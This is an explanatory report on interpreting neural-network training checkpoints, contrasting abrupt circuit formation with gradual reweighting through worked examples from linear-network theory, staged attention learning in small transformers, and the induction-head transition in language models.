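# Abrupt circuit formation or gradual reweighting: how to read the checkpoints of a neural network's training run

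## Two ways to read a series of checkpoints

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic whose result depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, its weights. Training starts from random weights and changes them in many small steps to reduce the loss, a measure of the network's error. A language model is a network trained in this way to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Its rules for predicting arise during training, without anyone writing them. To study how they arise, researchers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, along the way. Each checkpoint is a working network that researchers can run, take apart and compare with earlier and later ones after training has ended. The moments in training when checkpoints are saved, and the spacing between them, make up the checkpoint grid.

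The study of checkpoints belongs to developmental interpretability, a branch of the wider effort to work out what networks compute internally. Kendiukhov (2025), in *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*, contrasts it with the analysis of finished networks: developmental researchers ask how a mechanism came to be, and "what other circuits did it compete with and replace along the way". The second question presupposes that mechanisms compete and that the winner replaces the loser, which is the point in dispute.

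### The parts of a network that finishes a sentence

Most readers would complete the sentence "Anna and Tom went to the bakery, and Tom handed the bread to" with "Anna". A language model makes its prediction at the last position of the text, so to predict "Anna" it has to bring information about her forward from the beginning.

In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, attention heads move information between positions. A head computes a list of numbers called a query at the current position and another list, called a key, at each position it can look back to. It compares the query with all the keys, turns the matches into weights that add up to one, and uses these weights to blend a third set of lists, the values, which carry the content. A head whose query at "to" matches the key at "Anna" will mostly bring back content from "Anna". The other main component, the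 multi-layer perceptron or MLP, works on each position separately and transforms the information already there.

All these components write their results into one running total. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the total after the last layer $L$ as

$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{L} \left(\mathrm{Attn}_k + \mathrm{MLP}_k\right),$$

where $h_0$ stands for the input text in numerical form and each $\mathrm{Attn}_k$ is itself a sum over the heads of layer $k$. The network computes its score for every possible next token from this total. A researcher can therefore ask how much a single head adds to the score of "Anna" and how much to the score of "Tom". The accounting is approximate, because transformers also rescale the total as they go, but for any one input the rescaling acts roughly like a common factor on all contributions.

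A circuit is a set of components that together carry out an identifiable computation. Researchers have worked out a circuit for the Anna-and-Tom task, which is known as indirect object identification. According to Barez and colleagues, researchers look for a circuit by collecting prompts that call for a behaviour and finding the smallest set of components that recovers the model's performance on them. A circuit is therefore always specific to the prompts used to find it, and different prompts might lead to a different set of components.

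To learn whether a component matters, researchers ablate it, which means they remove its output or replace it with an average, and see what the network can no longer do. If ablating a head changes the answer from "Anna" to "Tom", the network needed that head. Kendiukhov also describes the reverse operation, activation patching, in which the researcher copies a component's activity from a run that gives the right answer into a run that fails, and checks whether this corrects the answer. Both operations measure influence, which is how much a mechanism changes the output at a given checkpoint. These measurements can be misleading. For example, Barez and colleagues mention the hydra effect, in which other components partly make up for an ablated one, making it look less important than it was.

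Information can also be present in a network without influencing its output. A probe, a small classifier trained to read some property off the network's internal activity, can show that the information is there, but Kendiukhov stresses that this doesn't establish whether the network uses it. A checkpoint may well hold a usable signal about Anna that has no effect on its answer.

### Three questions inside two readings

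Suppose an early checkpoint completes the sentence with "Tom", perhaps because it favours the most recent name, and a later one completes it with "Anna". On one reading, the model at first had no working circuit for picking out the other person, and one formed quickly between the two checkpoints and displaced the old mechanism. On the other reading, both mechanisms were active at both checkpoints, and training gradually shifted the balance between them until "Anna" became the more likely completion.

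Each of these stories answers three questions at once:

- Speed: how much training did the change take?
- Novelty: did a mechanism come into being, or did an existing one gain influence?
- Fate of the old mechanism: did it lose its influence, or does it still push for "Tom" and get outvoted?

Both the formation of a new circuit and the reweighting of existing ones can be abrupt or gradual. A new circuit can take half the run to form. Two circuits that have both worked for a long time can swap influence within a few steps if a later component that reads from them changes quickly. A new circuit can also take over the output while the old one keeps working. Formation is the appearance of a mechanism that did not previously exist in working form, and reweighting is a change in the relative influence of existing mechanisms. Replacement is the formation of a new mechanism followed by the loss of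 the old one's influence.

Novelty is the hardest of the three to define. Every weight exists from the first step, starting at a random value, so circuits form from existing weights, and researchers have to choose a standard for "working form". A researcher who counts a head as working once it puts 10% of its attention on the right name will date its formation earlier than one who requires 90%.

Both processes can also occur in one mechanism at different times. Kendiukhov summarises research on how language models learn new facts during continued training. At first a rough and inefficient circuit forms quickly, and the set of components in it changes a lot. After a turning point that set stays fairly stable, and training mostly refines what the components compute. Someone who compared only checkpoints from after that point would see gradual adjustment and could easily conclude that the circuit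 had always been there.

Much of the literature describes sudden changes in training as "phase changes" or "phase transitions", terms from physics for events such as the freezing of water. The terms suggest both a fast change and a new kind of organisation, so using them assumes answers to two of the three questions. This report therefore uses "phase change" below only when quoting an author.

### How wide is a transition?

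Speed can at least have a number. Let $t_{10}$, $t_{50}$ and $t_{90}$ be the training steps at which a quantity has gone through 10%, 50% and 90% of its total change. The transition width is the stretch from $t_{10}$ to $t_{90}$, and there are two yardsticks for it:

$$\frac{t_{90}-t_{10}}{T} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{t_{90}-t_{10}}{t_{50}},$$

where $T$ is the length of the whole run. The left-hand figure is the share of the run that the change took up. The right-hand one compares the change with the training that had gone before it, up to its midpoint.

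A change's share of the run and its relative width can give very different pictures of how abrupt it is. In a run of 100,000 steps, one ability might arrive between steps 1,000 and 3,000 and another between steps 60,000 and 62,000, both at a steady rate. Each goes from 10% to 90% in 1,600 steps, which is 1.6% of the run, so both look abrupt on a plot of the whole run. But the early change has a relative width of 0.8 (1,600 steps divided by the 2,000 before its midpoint), while the late one has a relative width of about 0.03 (1,600 divided by 61,000). If the researchers then continue the run to a million steps, the early change shrinks to 0.16% of the total, although the change itself is the same. Early changes are very likely to look abrupt as a share of the run, so researchers who call a change abrupt ought to say which measure they are using.

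It should also say how far apart the checkpoints were. If checkpoints were saved only every 5,000 steps, either change could happen entirely between two consecutive checkpoints, and one could report only an upper limit on its width. A quantity that rises and falls several times has no single width.

### A jump made of two straight lines

The width depends, too, on which quantity the researcher plots. Return to the bakery and suppose that two mechanisms decide the answer. The right one raises the score of "Anna", and the wrong one raises the score of "Tom". Over 100 training steps the right mechanism's contribution rises in a straight line from 0 to 4, while the wrong one's falls in a straight line from 4 to 0. The margin between the two scores is then

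$$m(t) = 0.08\,t - 4,$$

which runs from −4 to +4 without any bend.

If "Anna" and "Tom" are the only serious candidates, the model's probability for "Anna" is $1/(1+e^{-m})$. This probability rises slowly, from about 2% at the start of the run to about 98% at the end. It reaches 10% at about step 22, when the margin is −2.2, and 90% at about step 78, when the margin is +2.2, so the rise from 10% to 90% takes more than half of the run.

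Accuracy behaves quite differently. A test usually counts an answer as correct when the right token has the highest score, so all that matters is the sign of the margin, which changes at step 50. If every item in the test has this same margin, accuracy is 0% just before step 50 and 100% just after it. Items in a real test differ. Suppose that each carries a fixed bonus or handicap, spread evenly between −2 and +2. The easiest items then flip at step 25 and the hardest at step 75, and accuracy climbs in a straight line between them. Here are the widths for the same 100 steps, counting 10% and 90% of each quantity's own total change:

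| Quantity plotted | 10% of change | 90% of change | Share of run | Relative to midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | step 10 | step 90 | 80% | 1.6 |
| Probability of "Anna" | about step 24 | about step 76 | 51% | 1.0 |
| Accuracy, varied items | step 30 | step 70 | 40% | 0.8 |
| Accuracy, identical items | step 50 | step 50 | 0% | 0 |

Nothing in the first network changed abruptly. A second network has no mechanism for "Anna" until step 49, but by step 51 one has formed at full strength and the old habit has gone. On identical items, the two networks have almost the same accuracy curve, so a jump in accuracy alone can't show which reading is correct. The dispute over whether the sudden abilities of language models are artefacts of the metric starts from this kind of arithmetic. The probability would distinguish the two networks, because it jumps only in the second.

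Even a smoother quantity can be identical in networks whose mechanisms develop differently. Consider a third network, where the wrong mechanism stays at 4 throughout and the right one rises from 0 to 8. Its margin again goes from −4 to +4 and equals the first network's at every step, so its probability and accuracy do too. No test of the outputs on these items could distinguish the two networks, although the old mechanism has faded away in the first and is as strong as ever in the third. Ablation can distinguish them, assuming no other component compensates. Removing the right mechanism at step 100 reduces the first network's margin to 0, so it performs at chance. The third network's margin falls to −4, and it answers "Tom" with 98% probability.

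Even then, it is unclear whether the mechanism is new. If the right mechanism contributes nothing at step 0, it may not exist yet, or a head may already attend to "Anna" and copy the name forward while no later component uses its output. Distinguishing the two would require examining the head itself in the earliest checkpoints.

### Overlapping waves

Psychologists had a similar argument about children. Noba's *Cognitive Development in Childhood* explains that stage theories, such as Jean Piaget's, are about whether children pass through qualitatively different stages. Robert Siegler proposed overlapping waves theory as an alternative. *Strategy Use and Strategy Choice in Fraction Magnitude Comparison* (Fazio, DeWolf and Siegler, 2016) restates the theory that a person knows several ways of solving a problem at once, and with experience uses some more often and others less. A kindergartner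 may remember the answer to 2 + 1 but work out 4 + 3 by a slower, more reliable method. Trial-by-trial analysis showed that children use several strategies in arithmetic, although pooled data had suggested only one. The theory involves more than reweighting, since the discovery of new strategies is one of its four sources of improvement.

Evidence of this sort requires close observation. In *The microgenetic method* (1991), Siegler and Kevin Crowley ask researchers to observe individual children throughout the period of change, to do so frequently relative to the rate of change, and to analyse the results trial by trial.

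In *What Is the Shape of Developmental Change?*, Adolph, Robinson and colleagues (2008) took daily records of 32 infant motor skills over the first 18 months of life and deleted observations to imitate visits every 2 to 31 days. One infant's ability to stand unsupported had come and gone 21 times over several weeks, but with monthly samples it looked like a single step. Gaps longer than a week severely distorted the pattern of change, and estimates of when a skill began became less accurate as the gaps grew.

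Sparse sampling can make a wavering yes-or-no skill look abrupt, but it can also make a jumpy quantity look gradual. Adolph and colleagues cite daily measurements of infants' height, which show growth of as much as 1.65 cm in one day and then none for days or weeks. Quarterly or yearly measurements turn the same growth into the smooth curve of the standard chart. Adolph and colleagues point out that choosing the right spacing is circular, because it requires already knowing the shape of the change. Researchers who study networks can often get around this problem in a way that those who study infants cannot. If the interesting event seems to lie between two checkpoints, they can often restart training from the earlier one, with the same data in the same order, and save a copy at every step.

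## Plateaus and sudden drops in networks that can be solved exactly

For a few very simple networks, a formula gives the weights at every moment of training, so researchers don't need checkpoints to study them. The loss of these networks can still stay nearly flat for a long time and then drop suddenly, and the formula shows exactly how the weights change before and during the drop.

The standard example is a two-layer linear network, which Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) solved under certain conditions in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*. The network multiplies its input $x$ by a weight matrix $W_1$ and then by a second matrix $W_2$, so its output is $W_2W_1x$. A single matrix could produce the same outputs, but training two is different because the speed at which each matrix changes depends on the current size of the other.

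### One equation for each pattern in the data

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, trained such a network to take an item (a canary, a salmon, an oak or a rose) and output its properties, such as being able to move or fly. The singular value decomposition splits the correlations between items and properties into separate patterns, or modes. One mode separates the animals and their properties from the plants and theirs. Another separates the canary from the salmon. Each mode has a singular value $s$, which measures how strong the pattern is in the data. The animal-plant mode has a higher singular value than the canary-salmon mode because it accounts for more of the data.

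The network learns each mode separately. Let $a$ be the strength of a mode in the first layer and $b$ its strength in the second. Training changes them according to

$$\tau\frac{da}{dt} = b\,(s-ab), \qquad \tau\frac{db}{dt} = a\,(s-ab),$$

where $t$ is training time and $\tau$ is a constant that sets the pace (the smaller the training steps, the larger $\tau$). The mode reaches the output with strength $u = ab$, and the network has fully learned it when $u = s$. If $a$ and $b$ start out equal, the two equations combine into one:

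$$\tau\frac{du}{dt} = 2u\,(s-u).$$

The speed of learning is therefore proportional both to $u$, the strength that the mode already has, and to $s-u$, the strength that is still missing. Growth is slow at the beginning because $u$ is tiny, and slow again at the end because little is missing. The solution is an S-shaped curve,

$$u(t) = \frac{s}{1+\left(\dfrac{s}{u_0}-1\right)e^{-2st/\tau}},$$

where $u_0$ is the mode's strength at the start of training.

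This formula is exact only if the training steps are very small, the inputs are uncorrelated with one another, both layers start with the same strength in each mode, and the starting weights don't mix the modes. In practice, small random weights come close enough that the formula's curves fitted well when Saxe and colleagues simulated a linear network. The curves also reasonably approximated a network with a nonlinear function in its middle layer, though Saxe and colleagues warned that this agreement was "likely to be problem dependent".

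### The wait and the rise

Starting a mode at a smaller strength lengthens the plateau but doesn't slow the rise. With $\tau = 1$ and $s = 1$, a mode that starts at strength 0.001 is half learned at about $t = 3.45$, and its rise from 10% to 90% takes about 2.20 units of time. If the same mode starts at 0.000000001, it is half learned at about $t = 10.4$, three times as late, but the rise still takes about 2.20.

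The change does become more abrupt relative to the training that came before it: its relative width falls from 0.64 to 0.21. For any mode in this network the relative width is

$$\frac{\ln 81}{\ln(s/u_0-1)},$$

which goes to zero as the starting strength does. Saxe and colleagues proved the same for the transition's share of total training time, and they conclude that the transition can be arbitrarily sharp. But because of the logarithm, the approach to that limit is extremely slow. To bring the relative width down to 0.01, the mode would have to start at a strength of about $10^{-191}$, far below anything that the usual number formats for training can hold.

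In a network with only one matrix, modes that start at zero follow $s(1-e^{-t/\tau})$, a curve that climbs fastest at the start and then levels off. With $s = 1$ and $\tau = 1$, the rise from 10% to 90% takes 2.20, exactly as long as in the two-layer network. The single-matrix curve looks gradual and the two-layer curve looks abrupt, but their timing differs only in the plateau before the two-layer network's rise. In a single-matrix network, all modes also develop at the same pace, however strong they are in the data.

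Extra layers lengthen the plateau far more. For three matrices that start equally strong, the equation becomes $\tau\,du/dt = 3u^{4/3}(s-u)$. A mode with $s = 1$ reaches half strength at about $t = 9.1$ if it starts at 0.001, and at about $t = 999$ if it starts at a billionth. The rise takes about 2.0 in both cases, so its width relative to the time to half strength drops from 0.22 to 0.002. A jump this narrow would fall between two checkpoints on most checkpoint schedules.

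### Two modes make a staircase

Suppose the data also contain a stronger mode, with $s = 3$. Its plateau is shorter, and it rises three times as fast. The table shows when each mode reaches 10%, 50% and 90% of its final strength.

| Starting strength | Mode | 10% | 50% | 90% | Relative width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | $s=3$ | 0.97 | 1.33 | 1.70 | 0.55 |
| 0.001 | $s=1$ | 2.35 | 3.45 | 4.55 | 0.64 |
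| 0.000000001 | $s=3$ | 3.27 | 3.64 | 4.00 | 0.20 |
| 0.000000001 | $s=1$ | 9.26 | 10.36 | 11.46 | 0.21 |

Apart from the error that no linear network could avoid, the loss is the sum of $\tfrac12(s-u)^2$ over the modes. It starts at 5, falls to about 0.5 when the network learns the strong mode, and falls to 0 when it learns the weak one. With the larger start, the two drops almost merge. With the smaller start, the loss stays near 0.5 for more than 4 units of time between them, and the curve looks like a staircase. The weak mode accounts for only a tenth of the total drop, so its step would be easy to miss on a plot of a noisier run.

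During each plateau the weights are close to a saddle point, where the gradient of the loss is zero but moving in some directions would still reduce the loss. Training starts near one such point, with $a$ and $b$ both close to zero. Each grows at a rate proportional to the other, so while both are tiny they barely change. After the network has learned the strong mode, it is near another saddle point, where it can reduce the loss further only by learning the weak mode. This pattern, in which training slows near one saddle point after another and learns a piece of structure as it moves between them, is called saddle-to-saddle dynamics.

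*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Diagonal Linear Networks* (Pesme and Flammarion, 2023) works out the whole sequence for an even simpler network. It predicts a number as a weighted sum of its inputs, and each input's coefficient is the product of two trained weights. Every saddle point corresponds to the best fit possible with some subset of the inputs, with all other coefficients set to zero. The paper gives a step-by-step procedure for computing which saddle points training will visit and when it will leave each one. Training ends at the solution whose coefficients have the smallest sum of absolute values among those that fit the data best.

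The jumps become instantaneous only in the limit where the starting weights shrink to zero, and only if training time is rescaled. Without rescaling, the limit would be useless, because the closer to zero a network starts, the longer it takes to move at all. Pesme and Flammarion divided training time by the logarithm of one over the starting scale. A similar rescaling works for the mode with $s = 1$ in the two-layer network. Dividing time by $\ln(1/u_0)$ puts the half-way point at 0.5 for both starting strengths, while the width of the rise shrinks from 0.32 to 0.11. The curve approaches a vertical step in rescaled time, although the rise never gets any faster in the original time. Pesme and Flammarion have no result on how quickly real runs approach this limit, and in their experiments the agreement got worse after each saddle point.

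The plateaus and sudden drops depend on small starting weights. Kumar and Haupt (2025) explain in *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* that when the starting weights are large, they stay close to their initial values throughout training and the training dynamics are linear, much as in the network with a single matrix. The scale of the starting weights, which a researcher sets before training, can therefore determine whether the loss on the same data falls in steps or smoothly.

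### Attention patterns that appear in stages

Several groups have extended these results to transformers, each under strong simplifying assumptions. *Transformers learn through gradual rank increase* (Boix-Adsera, Littwin and colleagues, 2023) argues that the changes in a transformer's weights build up one independent direction at a time, much like the modes of a linear network. *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (Gopalani and Hu, 2025) points out that such proofs assume diagonal attention matrices and initial weights whose scale shrinks to zero.

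*Training dynamics of in-context learning in linear attention* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2025) studies transformers that infer a linear rule from examples in the prompt and apply it to a new case. These transformers omit the step that makes attention weights add up to one. Here too, the loss has more plateaus and drops when the network multiplies more weights together. If one matrix replaces the separate key and query matrices, the loss falls in one abrupt drop. If the two matrices are separate, as in ordinary transformers, the loss goes through a series of plateaus and drops, and the network uses one more principal component of the input data (a direction in which the data vary) after each drop.

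The most detailed picture of attention heads comes from Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion (2026), in *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers*. They generated sequences in which each token depends on the 12 before it, in three groups of four. The most recent group influences the next token most, and the most distant group influences it least. A one-layer transformer with three heads can solve the task by giving one group to each head, and training ended with this solution. At first every head spread its attention evenly. By step 60 all three attended mainly to the most recent group. By step 300 one head had moved to the middle group, and by step 1,000 each head had its own group. Yüksel and colleagues call the early phase competitive and the later one cooperative.

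To check that the predictions developed in the same order, they trained other transformers that could see only the last 4, 8 or 12 tokens. The full model's predictions came close to those of the 4-token model first, then the 8-token model, and finally the 12-token model. The network seems to have learned to find each group and to use it at the same time, since otherwise its predictions would not have matched these models so well during training.

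They then simplified the transformer and varied the conditions. Smaller initial attention weights slowed learning. When the initial weights were exactly zero, the heads stayed identical, so the network learned only the most important pattern. When the three groups were equally important, the network learned one pattern and then the other two together, which left only two stages. Smaller training sets also reduced the number of stages.

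The mathematical analysis covers less than the experiments. In it, the model predicts numbers instead of tokens, the inputs are independent of one another, and each head has a single position to learn. Yüksel and colleagues give conditions under which heads that start out nearly identical all converge on the dominant pattern, and they analyse how one head can then move away from it while the others compensate.

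### What changes during a plateau

A network can keep changing while its loss is flat. Gopalani and Hu trained a one-layer transformer with a single attention head to read 16 numbers, copy the first, and then give the sum of each neighbouring pair modulo 17. Every training step used new sequences, so the network couldn't improve by memorising. Its loss plateaued for a long time and then dropped rapidly to its optimum.

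During the plateau, the network already copied the first number correctly, but its other answers were mostly repetitions. Within about 50 steps, roughly 80% of its output tokens matched the next one. By then, its internal states at different positions had also become almost parallel, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.95 (1 means the vectors point the same way), so the network treated most positions as if they were the same.

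Gopalani and Hu measured the share of attention that went to the positions needed for each answer. This share is a progress measure, a quantity computed from the network's internals that tracks how far a mechanism has developed. It rose from near 0 to near 0.8 over training. Between steps 50 and 150, it increased noticeably while the loss barely moved. The repetitions and the similarity between internal states declined over the same period.

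This alone would show only that attention improved before the loss did, but Gopalani and Hu also intervened on attention directly. When they multiplied attention to the correct positions by 10 from the start of training, the network learned faster and its internal states never became as similar. When they multiplied it by 0.5 or 0.2, the plateau lasted much longer. The plateau disappeared when they took the attention weights and embeddings from a trained network, kept them fixed, and trained everything else from scratch. Doing the same with the MLP made little difference. Slow learning of the attention pattern therefore held the network back, although Gopalani and Hu do not explain why it is so slow.

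They looked for the same symptoms in language models. In several sizes of Pythia, a family of open models with published checkpoints, the similarity between internal states rose from 0.4–0.65 to above 0.9 within a few training steps. In the open model OLMo-2 7B, it was about 0.93 at step 150, the earliest available checkpoint, and fell to about 0.43 by step 600. These checks covered the repetitions and the similarity of internal states, but the evidence that attention is the bottleneck comes from the small transformers, where the correct attention pattern is known in advance.

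### Do the earlier patterns survive?

In the two-layer linear network, a mode that has reached full strength stays there, and later modes add to it without replacing it.

Even so, the network's answers can look as if it had replaced an old belief with a new one. In the data that Saxe and colleagues used, only the canary can fly. On a scale where a true property scores 1, the network's score for "the salmon can fly" first rises to 1/4, because one item in four can fly. It then rises to 1/2 as the network learns to separate animals from plants, because one of the two animals can fly. The score falls to 0 only when the network learns to separate the canary from the salmon. The animal-plant mode still contributes as much as before, but the canary-salmon mode now contributes −1/2, which cancels the error. The outputs alone might wrongly suggest that the network had unlearned its mistaken generalisation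 about animals. Ablating the canary-salmon mode in the finished network would bring the score back to 1/2.

Staircases don't always involve only accumulation, however. Pesme and Flammarion give an example with two correlated inputs whose correct coefficients are −0.2 and 2. The network first uses only the first input and gives it a coefficient of +0.2, which has the wrong sign but helps because that input partly stands in for the second. When the network starts using the second input, the first coefficient falls back to zero, and it reaches −0.2 later. This mid-run change counts as replacement, because one mechanism has formed and another has lost all its influence. Pesme and Flammarion could rule out such reversals only for data with nearly uncorrelated inputs and clear gaps between the sizes of the correct coefficients.

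The answer can also depend on whether one studies the whole network or a single head. In the transformers of Yüksel and colleagues, the network as a whole kept attending to the most recent group of tokens and began attending to the others as well. But a researcher who followed only the head that moved away from the most recent group would see one attention pattern replace another.

It is less clear whether the modes of a linear network are new than whether they last. Each mode is present from the first step with strength $u_0$ and grows exponentially during the plateau. In the example with $s = 1$ and a starting strength of 0.001, the mode becomes a hundred times stronger by $t = 2.35$, while its contribution to the loss falls by only about a fifth. On a logarithmic scale, this growth is a straight line with no jump. The mode forms at $t = 2.35$ if it must reach 10% of its final strength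 to count as working, but if any strength above zero is enough, it existed from the start and training only increased its influence.

Matching the shape of a network's learning curves doesn't settle whether it formed new circuits abruptly or gradually reweighted existing ones. Nam, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers should first study the dynamics that come from multiplying layers together, and turn to nonlinear functions only after exploring the limits of that approach. Their main evidence on sudden abilities comes from a two-layer nonlinear network that learned many parity tasks (deciding whether the number of ones among certain bits is odd or even), some far more common in the data than others. A simple product model, calibrated only on the most common task, closely predicted when the network would learn the rest. But the simple model has a ready-made function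 for every task and adjusts only how strongly each one counts, and it still reproduces the learning curves of a network that had to build those functions from random weights.

### What remains unproved

Formal results on saddle-to-saddle dynamics cover linear networks and, for particular kinds of data, two-layer nonlinear networks. For deeper networks, Kumar and Haupt describe saddle-to-saddle dynamics over the whole of training as an open problem. Their own proof covers only training near a single saddle point where some neurons' incoming and outgoing weights are all zero. It applies to networks in which multiplying all weights by a positive factor multiplies the output by a fixed power of that factor. If training starts close enough to such a saddle point, it stays nearby for a long time. Meanwhile, those neurons' weights stay small but settle on a direction, which determines which neurons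 will become active next. Kumar and Haupt have observed what happens after the network leaves the saddle point only in experiments, where training moved towards another saddle point of the same kind.

Their proof also assumes continuous training, with infinitely small steps and no randomness in the choice of examples, whereas language models learn from random batches in steps of finite size. A staircase in the loss of a deep transformer is therefore compatible with saddle-to-saddle dynamics, but no theorem yet shows that those dynamics cause it.

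## Induction heads in language models: a sudden change traced to a mechanism

Early in a language model's training, the loss suddenly falls faster for a while. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) called this event "the phase change" and linked it to the induction head, an attention head that continues patterns from earlier in the text. Other researchers had already reported sudden changes in what networks can do, but as far as Olsson's team knew, nobody had explained one by a mechanism inside the network.

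### How an induction head continues a pattern

Take the four tokens "kettle moss seven kettle". Nothing about English suggests what comes next, but if the sequence is repeating itself, the answer is "moss". A transformer can work this out with two attention heads in different layers:

1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from every position to the one just before it. At "moss" it brings back information about "kettle" and adds it to the running total, so this position now also holds a record of the token before it.
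2. In a later layer, the induction head computes a query at the second "kettle" that matches any position whose preceding token was "kettle". Its keys read what the previous-token head wrote, so the key at "moss" matches.
3. The induction head copies the content from that position forward and raises the score of "moss".

An ordinary one-layer transformer can't do this, because a head compares only the information at two positions, and in the first layer the position of "moss" contains nothing about "kettle". With two layers, the rule works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred together in training.

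Olsson and colleagues call a head an induction head if, on a repeated sequence of random tokens, it attends to an earlier copy of the token that should come next and raises that token's logit. Because the tokens are random, ordinary word statistics can't help predict them. The prefix-matching score measures the average share of a head's attention that goes to these earlier copies when a sequence of 25 random tokens appears four times in a row. Real heads' scores fall along a continuum.

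The description fits the previous-token head better than the induction head. In a comment published with the paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, reported replacing each head's attention with an idealised pattern in two-layer transformers without MLPs and measuring how much of the head's benefit to the loss remained. Perfect previous-token attention kept 99% of the benefit. For the induction head, a rule based on exact matches of one token kept only about 65%, and adding matches of two tokens in a row recovered another 10%.

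### Four changes in one window

Olsson and colleagues analysed checkpoints from 34 transformers, the largest with 40 layers and 13 billion parameters (trained weights). They wanted to know whether induction heads are behind in-context learning, which they define as a model's ability to predict later tokens in a text better than earlier ones. They measured it with the score

$$L_{500}-L_{50},$$

where $L_n$ is the average loss on the $n$th token of a text. The score is negative when the later token is easier to predict, and its size shows how much easier.

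In models with more than one layer, the size of the score was under 0.15 nats (the unit of loss when it uses natural logarithms) until about 2.5 billion tokens of training. By about 5 billion tokens it had reached roughly 0.4 nats, and it stayed there for the rest of training. A gap of 0.4 nats means that the model typically gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50, compared with about 1.16 times for a gap of 0.15 nats.

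Three other things changed in the same window. The prefix-matching scores of some heads rose sharply. The loss curve had a visible bump, the only place where it wasn't steadily levelling off. The models' predictions also began to change in a different direction. The researchers recorded each checkpoint's loss on 10,000 tokens from different texts, then used principal component analysis to plot each checkpoint as a point in two dimensions. The path from checkpoint to checkpoint turned abruptly during the window. One-layer models showed none of these changes.

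A cut-off in the metric can't explain the jumps, because losses and shares of attention, unlike accuracy, have no cut-off.

During the window, the models became much better at completing "The Dursleys" in the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, where it occurs several times. They became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first mention of "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs". A mechanism that copies whatever followed a word's previous occurrence would be expected to make this error.

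### Moving the change and removing the heads

Two things can change together without one causing the other, so Olsson and colleagues also altered the architecture to make induction heads easier to build. In their "smeared key" models, each head $h$ blends the key at position $j$ with the key just before it:

$$k_j^h \;\leftarrow\; \sigma(\alpha^h)\,k_j^h + \bigl(1-\sigma(\alpha^h)\bigr)\,k_{j-1}^h.$$

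Training sets the number $\alpha^h$, and the function $\sigma$ turns it into a proportion between 0 and 1. With smeared keys, a single head can find "the position after kettle" without relying on an earlier layer. One-layer models with smeared keys showed a sharp improvement in in-context learning, which ordinary one-layer models never showed. In two-layer models with smeared keys, the improvement came earlier than in ordinary two-layer models.

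This experiment shows that in-context learning improves when the network has an easy way to build an induction head. The paper also raises a rival explanation, that the network might at this point learn to make its layers work together in general, with induction heads as only one of the results. But in-context learning improved in the same way in the smeared-key model with only one attention layer, so the improvement doesn't require cooperation between attention layers, although such cooperation may contribute in deeper models. Smeared keys could also help any other mechanism that needs to know the preceding token, so the experiment doesn't isolate induction heads completely.

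Olsson and colleagues measured the heads' influence directly by removing one head at a time at each saved checkpoint of small models with up to six layers. They ran more than 50,000 of these ablations. In models without MLPs, almost all in-context learning came from induction heads, from the start of the phase change until the end of training. The researchers considered the result only suggestive for models with MLPs. An MLP can combine the outputs of several heads, so the effects of removing heads one at a time no longer add up.

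The main ablations kept later heads' attention patterns fixed as they were in the intact network. This isolates what each head passes on directly but understates the importance of the previous-token head, which mainly affects where the induction head attends.

Removing an induction head also moved the model's predictions back towards what they had been before the window. Older mechanisms may still have been working, but the predictions would move the same way if those mechanisms were gone, because the model would lose its gains on repeated text. The experiments didn't measure the older mechanisms separately, so the results don't show whether induction heads added to them or replaced them.

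### Why the evidence is weaker for large models

Olsson and colleagues did not run ablations on their full-scale models, which range from 13 million to 13 billion parameters, because the compute needed to test every head grows faster than model size. They also had only 14 or 15 checkpoints for each model, saved at steps that double each time. For the models with up to 16 layers, neighbouring checkpoints fall at about 2.1, 4.3 and 8.6 billion tokens, so only one is inside the phase change window. Two quantities that seem to jump together at this spacing could have changed more than a billion tokens apart.

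The small models have 200 checkpoints each, one for every 50 million tokens. Their transition appears at roughly 1 to 3 billion tokens, which about 40 checkpoints cover. The researchers raised the learning rate, which controls the size of the training steps, until 1.5 billion tokens. They don't believe that a scheduled change like this caused the transition, but the two overlap in the small models.

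A shared cause is also more plausible in larger models. They have many more heads, and other mechanisms that combine heads from different layers might form in the same window. Together, these mechanisms could contribute more to in-context learning than induction heads do.

The constant score after the window is also ambiguous. It stays near 0.4 nats in models of very different sizes, but it is the difference between the losses at tokens 50 and 500, which both keep falling by the same amount as training continues. New mechanisms could explain the drop at token 500, and the heads that do the copying can also change. The case that induction heads account for most in-context learning is therefore stronger at the end of the window than at the end of training.

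### One percent of the run, or a doubling of the data

Olsson and colleagues place the window "maybe 1-2% of the way through training" for large models. If it opens at 1% and closes at 2%, its width is about 1% of the run, so the change sounds extremely abrupt when measured against the whole run. Over the same window, from 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, the amount of text the model has seen doubles. Dividing the window's width by its midpoint of 3.75 billion tokens gives 0.67, close to the 0.64 for a mode that starts at strength 0.001 in the two-layer linear network.

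In the small models, a change from 1 to 3 billion tokens takes up 20% of a 10-billion-token run and has a relative width of 1.0. That share of the run is twenty times the share in the large models, but the relative width is only one and a half times as large. The change looks narrow in the large models mainly because their training continued for so long afterwards.

These figures treat the reported windows as widths, which is only approximately right. The researchers chose the windows from the slope of the in-context learning score rather than from its 10% and 90% points, and the range for small models may partly reflect differences between models.

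### Predicting when the heads appear

The timing turns out to be quite predictable. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained two-layer transformers with 50 million parameters on a billion tokens of web text. They varied the batch size $B$, the number of texts in each training step, from 4 to 512. They also varied the context size $C$, the length of each text in tokens, from 4 to 2,048. To date the start of the rise, they fitted straight segments to the best prefix-matching score among all heads and took the first bend. The number of training steps before this bend was approximately

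$$U = \frac{574{,}000}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}.$$

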